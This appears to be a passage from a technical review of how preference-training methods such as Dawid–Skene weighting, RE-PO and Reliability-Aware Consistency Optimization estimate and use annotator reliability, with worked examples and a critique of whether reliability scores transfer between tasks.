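According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. In the detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

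The researchers studied majority labels by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 labels relative to drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. A useful comparison would be the number of labels that flip when half the annotators are removed at random.

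Symmetric random noise should not move averages in this way. Suppose two groups think a prompt deserves a rating of 60, but the second group makes larger errors, which are as often too high as too low. Both groups' ratings would still average about 60. Removing the second group would make the ratings less scattered but leave the average about the same.

Careless answers can be an exception because the scale has limits. Someone who picks ratings at random averages about 50, which is too low for prompts that careful annotators consider very harmful. But random answers would have to be common to produce a gap of 13.2 points. If the careful half averaged 80, the other half would need to answer about 44% of prompts at random.

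A difference in values is another possible explanation, because the inconsistency ratio doesn't directly measure choice noise. Suppose Nina rates every prompt about weapons 100 and every prompt about privacy 30, while Omar rates the most dangerous third of prompts on each theme 100 and the rest 0. Each would repeat their own ratings if asked again. But Nina's ratio is 0, because her ratings never vary within a theme, and Omar's is about 1, because his vary as much within a theme as they do overall. If the themes are equally common, Nina's average rating is 65 and Omar's is about 33, so removing Omar for inconsistency would make the combined ratings stricter without removing any noise.

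### Which data can separate person, task and session

To separate these effects, researchers need choice-noise scores for the same people on at least two tasks and at least two occasions. None of these projects provides them.

| Data | What the data can separate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Four relabelling tasks, *Consistency is Key* | General consistency from consistency on one task | Session effects, because two rounds give only one agreement score per task |
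| Months of online work, Hata and colleagues | Lasting differences in accuracy on one task from change over time | General ability and skill at that task |
| Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin and colleagues | Early batches from late ones, for the group | Changes in noise and changes in standards |
| Cattle images, Morinaga and colleagues | The average benefit of a test on the same task or another | Ability, diligence and the particular workers recruited |
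| PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues | Annotator effects from shared theme effects | Interaction, session effects and sampling error |

The four relabelling tasks come closest, because the same 16 people did all of them twice. One could correlate their agreement scores on different tasks, but with 16 people a true correlation of zero would often produce estimates as far apart as −0.5 and 0.5. Hata and colleagues had far more workers, but only 25 of them completed at least 100 tasks in each of the three kinds of work.

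Developers could collect better data by hiding repeated items in ordinary batches. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session, and say that a reliable individual score requires at least 15 to 20 repeats. That many repeats is enough to find someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank ordinary labellers. With 20 repeats, a labeller whose true rate of agreement with themselves is 75% would have a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 94%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 290 repeats.

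## Tests of reliability weighting: gains, and losses when noise shifts

Few developers could give every labeller hundreds of hidden repeats. Most reliability-weighting methods instead score labellers by how well their answers fit with everyone else's.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method of reliability weighting in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority vote, and scores each labeller against those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to labellers with high scores, and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing. The method assumes that labellers make errors independently.

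Suppose three labellers compare the same 100 pairs of answers. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, but the developer doesn't know this and has no answer key. On average, all three agree on 45 pairs, the first disagrees with the other two on 13, and each of the others is alone on 21.

1. The developer takes the majority vote as the right answer. The first labeller matches it on 87 pairs and the others on 79 each.
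2. The developer treats these scores as accuracies and reconsiders the 13 pairs on which the first labeller is alone. The chance that the first is wrong and the others are right is proportional to 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.081. The chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.038. The first labeller is therefore right with a probability of 32%.
3. The developer scores everyone again, this time giving the first labeller 32% of the credit on those pairs and treating the other pairs in the same way.
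4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new scores.

| Round | First labeller's score | Each other labeller's score | Chance that the first is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% | 44% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The scores reach the true accuracies although nobody supplied any right answers. This works because the first labeller agrees with each of the other two on 66 pairs, while those two agree with each other on only 58.

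But accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would produce the same pattern of votes. Starting from the majority vote rules out these lower accuracies by assuming that most labellers are usually right, so the method learns any mistake that most of them share.

### When old weights stop working

Once the developer knows the accuracies, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each labeller by the logarithm of their odds of being right, log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). The first labeller gets a weight of 2.20 and the other two get 0.85 each. The first labeller therefore outweighs the other two combined and decides every pair, so the combined answer is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a simple majority vote.

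Suppose the three labellers then move to a new task where the first and second swap accuracies. With the old weights, the first labeller still decides every result.

| | First labeller stays best | First and second swap |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 90% | 70% |
| Simple majority | 86.8% | 86.8% |

The old weights gain 3.2 percentage points if the first labeller stays best and lose 16.8 if not. If these are the only two possibilities, the old weights help on average only when the probability that the first labeller stays best is above 84%. The loss is this large because the weights let one labeller's choice decide the result. With more labellers per pair and smaller differences between them, both the loss and the gain would usually be smaller.

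### RE-PO: scoring labellers against the chatbot

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to chatbot training. It compares each label with the predictions of the chatbot in training, instead of comparing labellers with one another, so it needs only one label per pair.

They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. At any point in training, the chatbot implies a probability p that the answer the labeller chose is the better one. DPO minimises −log p, which treats every label as right. RE-PO instead gives each labeller an accuracy, a, and calculates how confident to be in each label:

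confidence = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

It then trains the chatbot with the loss

−confidence × log p − (1 − confidence) × log(1 − p).

After each batch, it moves each labeller's accuracy towards the average confidence in their labels.

Suppose a labeller with 90% accuracy picks an answer that the chatbot gives a 20% chance of being better. Confidence in the label is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the labeller's accuracy were 60%, that confidence would be 27%. The label pushes the chatbot towards the chosen answer with a strength of confidence minus p, where p is the chatbot's probability that the answer is better (here 20%). In DPO, the strength is 1 − p.

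| Chatbot's probability for the chosen answer | Push in DPO | Push in RE-PO, 90% accurate labeller | Push in RE-PO, 60% accurate labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

RE-PO therefore nearly ignores a label that strongly contradicts the chatbot, even if it comes from a labeller with a good score. Cao and colleagues say such labels reverse the direction of training, but under their own formula the push stays positive for any labeller with an accuracy above 50%.

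Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with two small chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a chatbot's answers are better than a reference model's. The table gives win rates corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training data | Accuracy scores | Mistral-7B, DPO → RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, DPO → RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | One shared by all labels | 28.5% → 35.5% | 40.8% → 44.1% |
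| MultiPref | One for each of 227 people | 28.8% → 31.8% | 36.7% → 41.1% |

The largest gain, 7 points, can't come from knowing which labellers to trust, because the labels came from AI models and the researchers treated them all as one labeller's work. The MultiPref labels came from real people, each with their own score, and the gains were similar. Testing RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared score would show how much the individual scores add. They may add little, since a shared score already reduces the influence of labels that contradict the chatbot.

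The 7-point gain also depends on the starting accuracy, which Cao and colleagues set to 90%. Starting from 55%, 75% or 99% gave win rates of about 31%, which is still better than DPO but by less than half as much. They also combined RE-PO with three other training losses, and it improved the win rate in every case. But in two of the eight combinations of loss and chatbot, softening every label by the same amount improved it more.

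Cao and colleagues proved that the accuracy scores converge on the true values if the chatbot's own probabilities are correct. They checked this in a simulation by corrupting a known share of the labels in copies of a dataset, and the scores closely followed the true accuracies. But each simulated labeller had a fixed accuracy, and real people's accuracy may not be stable.

### Reliability-Aware Consistency Optimization

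*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* stays closer to Dawid and Skene. Its first step is to run their method on pairs that several people have each labelled as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Each labeller gets an accuracy for each of the three possible correct labels, and the average of the three is their reliability score. The researchers then discard the pairs that the method classifies as ties.

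The second step, Reliability-Aware Consistency Optimization, reduces the influence of pairs on which reliable labellers disagree. It leaves out tie votes, adds up the reliability scores on each side and calculates A's share of the total, S. With the default settings, the loss for each pair is then:

consistency = 1 + S × log₂(S) + (1 − S) × log₂(1 − S)

weight = (1 + tanh(consistency)) / 2

loss = −weight × log p.

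The function tanh rises from 0 to 0.76 as consistency goes from 0 to 1. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, so the split pair keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one. If four equally reliable labellers split three to one, the weight is 0.59. It falls to 0.53 if the dissenter has a reliability score of 0.8 and the others have 0.5, and rises to 0.66 if the dissenter has 0.5 and the others have 0.8.

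The researchers trained two chatbots with three loss functions on two datasets and measured each result in three ways. Their method improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them significantly, and made four slightly worse. They also tested each step of the method separately by training Llama-3-8B on MultiPref with DPO. The last column shows results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests.

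| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene step. But this step also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removed about a fifth of the pairs that DPO would have trained on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping disputed pairs, which a developer could do without scoring annotators. Dropping the same number of pairs using an unweighted vote would test this. The researchers did remove labels that annotators had marked as uncertain, which raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, but this affected only 4% of labels.

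The second dataset, HelpSteer2, is weaker evidence because it doesn't record who gave each label. The researchers treated the first label on every pair as the work of one annotator, the second as the work of another, and so on. They found that scoring patterns differed between positions, so the positions may partly correspond to particular people. But if each position mixes many people, the gains on this dataset can't come from identifying reliable annotators. In the case with the largest gain, reliability weighting raised a chatbot's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the same chatbot had scored 36.9% before any of this training.

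### One score for every subject

Both methods learn a single reliability score for each labeller and apply it to every subject. Someone who judges code carefully and poetry carelessly gets a score in between, which gives them too little influence over code and too much over poetry. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical review that many methods for choosing between labellers also assume a labeller is equally reliable on every subject.

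A labeller's score can also depend on which pairs they happen to receive. Reliability-Aware Consistency Optimization says that its scores allow for difficulty, but in its model a labeller's error rates are the same on easy and hard pairs. If everyone else is evenly split, a labeller gets only about half the credit whichever answer they pick. In the paper's examples, four labellers agreed about two explanations of a Sierpinski triangle but split two against two over advice on keeping food warm. A labeller who mostly received pairs of the second kind would look less reliable than an equally careful colleague. RE-PO has less of this problem, because when the chatbot rates two answers as equally good, confidence in the label equals the labeller's existing score, so the score doesn't change.

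Scoring people by agreement can also penalise a consistent minority. Suppose four labellers always choose the more concise answer and a fifth always chooses the more detailed one. If the two rules favour the same answer on 60 of 100 pairs, the Dawid–Skene method gives the fifth labeller a score of about 60% and the others about 100%, even though the fifth labeller has no choice noise.

In RE-PO, this penalty can reinforce itself. As the chatbot learns the majority's preferences, it assigns lower probability to the minority's choices, which lowers the minority's scores and reduces their influence on the next round of training. In MultiPref, Cao and colleagues found a group of annotators with much lower scores than the rest. They call these annotators noisy, but they also describe the labels as systematically inconsistent with the chatbot's preferences, which unusual values would explain equally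 well. Such a score might carry over to new tasks, because people's values last, but a developer who used it would be suppressing a point of view. This may have happened when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Instead of ranking people, a developer can estimate how noisy each kind of feedback is. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulations where people communicated a goal by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot partway. For each kind of feedback, they estimated β from five responses to each of four practice goals, then used that β to learn a new goal from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, the estimated β worked much better than assuming a β of 1 and almost as well as the true β.

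In their user study with seven people, they fitted β on four goals and tested it on a fifth. The fitted β helped with the slippery controls. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could use the fitted β to request comparisons instead of noisy demonstrations.

This is a real though small test of whether a noise estimate carries over to a new goal. But the fifth goal used the same grid and controls as the other four. The method also needs only the task effect to be stable. If slippery controls make everyone noisier, the estimate is useful even if people's noise rankings change completely between goals.

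### A separate β for each labeller and question

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the labeller and the question. They simulated four teachers, each with a speciality. A teacher's β was highest for comparisons at the centre of that speciality and fell along a bell curve as the comparisons became less familiar. PEBBLE, an existing algorithm, then learned to control simulated machines from the teachers' answers. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

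| Choice of teacher | Balancing a pole on a cart | Making a figure walk |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Highest β for the question | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |

Choosing the specialist more than tripled the reward for walking. The gain in balancing is less certain because the results varied widely between runs. Some comparisons fell between specialities, where no teacher was reliable. Asking for comparisons between more similar movements made this less common. It raised the average reward for walking further, to 950, but lowered the average for balancing to 580, perhaps because comparing similar movements often provides little information.

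These figures show how much a developer could gain from knowing everyone's β on every question. The algorithm received the true values, so it didn't have to estimate them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this would be impossible with real people. Estimating β separately for each person and subject would also leave fewer answers for each estimate, and a developer would have to make new estimates for every new subject.

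Liu and colleagues' estimates for groups of PRISM annotators are a step towards real labellers. Choosing both the conversations and the annotators gave better reward estimates than choosing only one or choosing at random. But the method estimates β separately for each topic, so this result doesn't test whether an estimate for one topic holds for another.

### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues, who lower β for answers that look biased, don't score people at all. A language model estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula for β is

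β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. A person who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps a high β for that answer, while someone who falls for it gets a low one.

They tested the method with simulated labels on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. In the main test, each question had three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the right answer. If all four labels have the same β, a reward model learns to favour the biased answer, whatever that β is. It learns to favour the right answer only if that answer's label has a β more than three times that of each other label. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a D of 0.3 for the right answer's label and 0.7 for the others gives β values of 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of about seven.

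The table gives the share of unbiased answers from the trained chatbots on 2,900 test questions. Before training, the share was 42.4%.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These gains are far larger than those of RE-PO or Reliability-Aware Consistency Optimization, but the test was also much more favourable. Every question had a right answer, and the language model had been asked to look for the kind of errors that occurred. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

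The method therefore works when a language model can already tell which answer is biased, but in that case a developer might simply use the model's own answers. Its effect is less clear on questions of taste, where no answer is wrong and the judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias. The method avoids assuming that a person's reliability lasts, but the judge has to stay reliable when the task changes.

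### Shrunken and updated weights

A developer who wants to weight labellers can protect against changes in their ranking by shrinking the weights towards their average. In the example with three labellers, the log-odds weights were 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, with an average of 1.30. Moving each weight halfway to the average gives 1.75, 1.07 and 1.07. The other two labellers can then outvote the first, so the result is the same as a simple majority, which is right 86.8% of the time whether or not the accuracies swap. The first labeller can outvote the other two only if the developer keeps more than 72% of each weight's distance from the average. If the fraction kept equals the correlation between tasks, that correlation would have to be above 0.72. The correlations between the experimental tasks in the Chinese supermarket study were between 0.25 and 0.41.

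Shrinkage would also help with labellers who have done little work. On MultiPref, most reliability scores from the Dawid–Skene step were between 0.5 and 0.8, but some were below 0.4, mainly those of people who had labelled very few pairs. Shrinkage would have kept their scores near the average until there was better evidence.

Some crowdsourcing methods combine this idea with information from other tasks. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes one that carries workers' scores over to a new task in proportion to how similar the tasks seem. This made unreliable scores on the new task steadier. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes one that estimates workers' reliability across several tasks from their ability and each task's characteristics.

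The other protection is to measure people again. This may rarely be necessary on a single task, since Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy changed by only about three points over months. When the task changes, even a short test can help. Suppose the developer in the three-labeller example tests the first two labellers on ten pairs from the new task whose answers are known, then follows the higher scorer, tossing a coin if they tie. This picks the better labeller 87% of the time, just above the 84% needed to beat a majority vote. With 20 pairs, the figure rises to 95%. Real labellers usually differ by less than 20 points, so they would need a longer test. Many RLHF questions also have no trusted answer to test against.

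RE-PO updates its scores after every batch, and Cao and colleagues tested how far each update should move them. The win rate was 35.5% when each batch moved the score 10% of the way to its new value, 30.1% when it moved the score 1% of the way, and 31.1% when the new value replaced the old score entirely. Slow updates probably left the score out of date, and fast ones made it erratic. But this test used the data with one imaginary labeller, whose score changed because the chatbot was learning. The best rate could be quite different for real people, who get tired or change their standards.

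### Carrying scores to a new task

The test by Sun and colleagues comes closest to applying real people's scores from one task to another. They recruited 27 people for one experiment and 35 for another, and asked them yes-or-no questions about pictures. Everyone answered questions about three subjects, such as elephants, clownfish and planes, and then about a new one, such as petunias. The researchers chose the best 7 from the first group and the best 9 from the second, which amounts to giving the others a weight of zero. The table gives the accuracy of the people each method chose.

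| Basis for choosing people | Petunias | Lenten roses |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of practice questions for everyone | 76.4% | 95.6% |
| Practice questions, dropping the weaker half each round | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| As above, plus accuracy on earlier subjects | 78.1% | 95.0% |
| As above, plus predicted learning | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| Best possible choice | 91.4% | 100% |

Adding people's accuracy on earlier subjects improved the choice by only 1.0 and 0.6 points. On Lenten roses, the result was still slightly worse than giving everyone the same number of practice questions and ignoring their history. With so few people, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The simulations don't settle whether accuracy carries over between subjects, because the researchers assumed it does when they drew the correlations at random from values between 0 and 1. The full method's advantage in the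 simulations shrank as workers answered more practice questions on the new subject.

None of the tests of preference training shows that a labeller's reliability carries over to new data. RE-PO and Reliability-Aware Consistency Optimization use each labeller's score on the same data that produced it. Horter and colleagues trained a chatbot on one set of questions about anchoring bias and tested it on another, where it gave unbiased answers 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% before training. This shows only that the chatbot's training carried over to new questions.

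No published study seems to have estimated labellers' weights on one preference task, applied them to another and compared the result with equal weights. MultiPref records who gave each label, so a researcher could estimate weights on factual questions and test them on creative writing requests, if enough of the 227 annotators worked on both.
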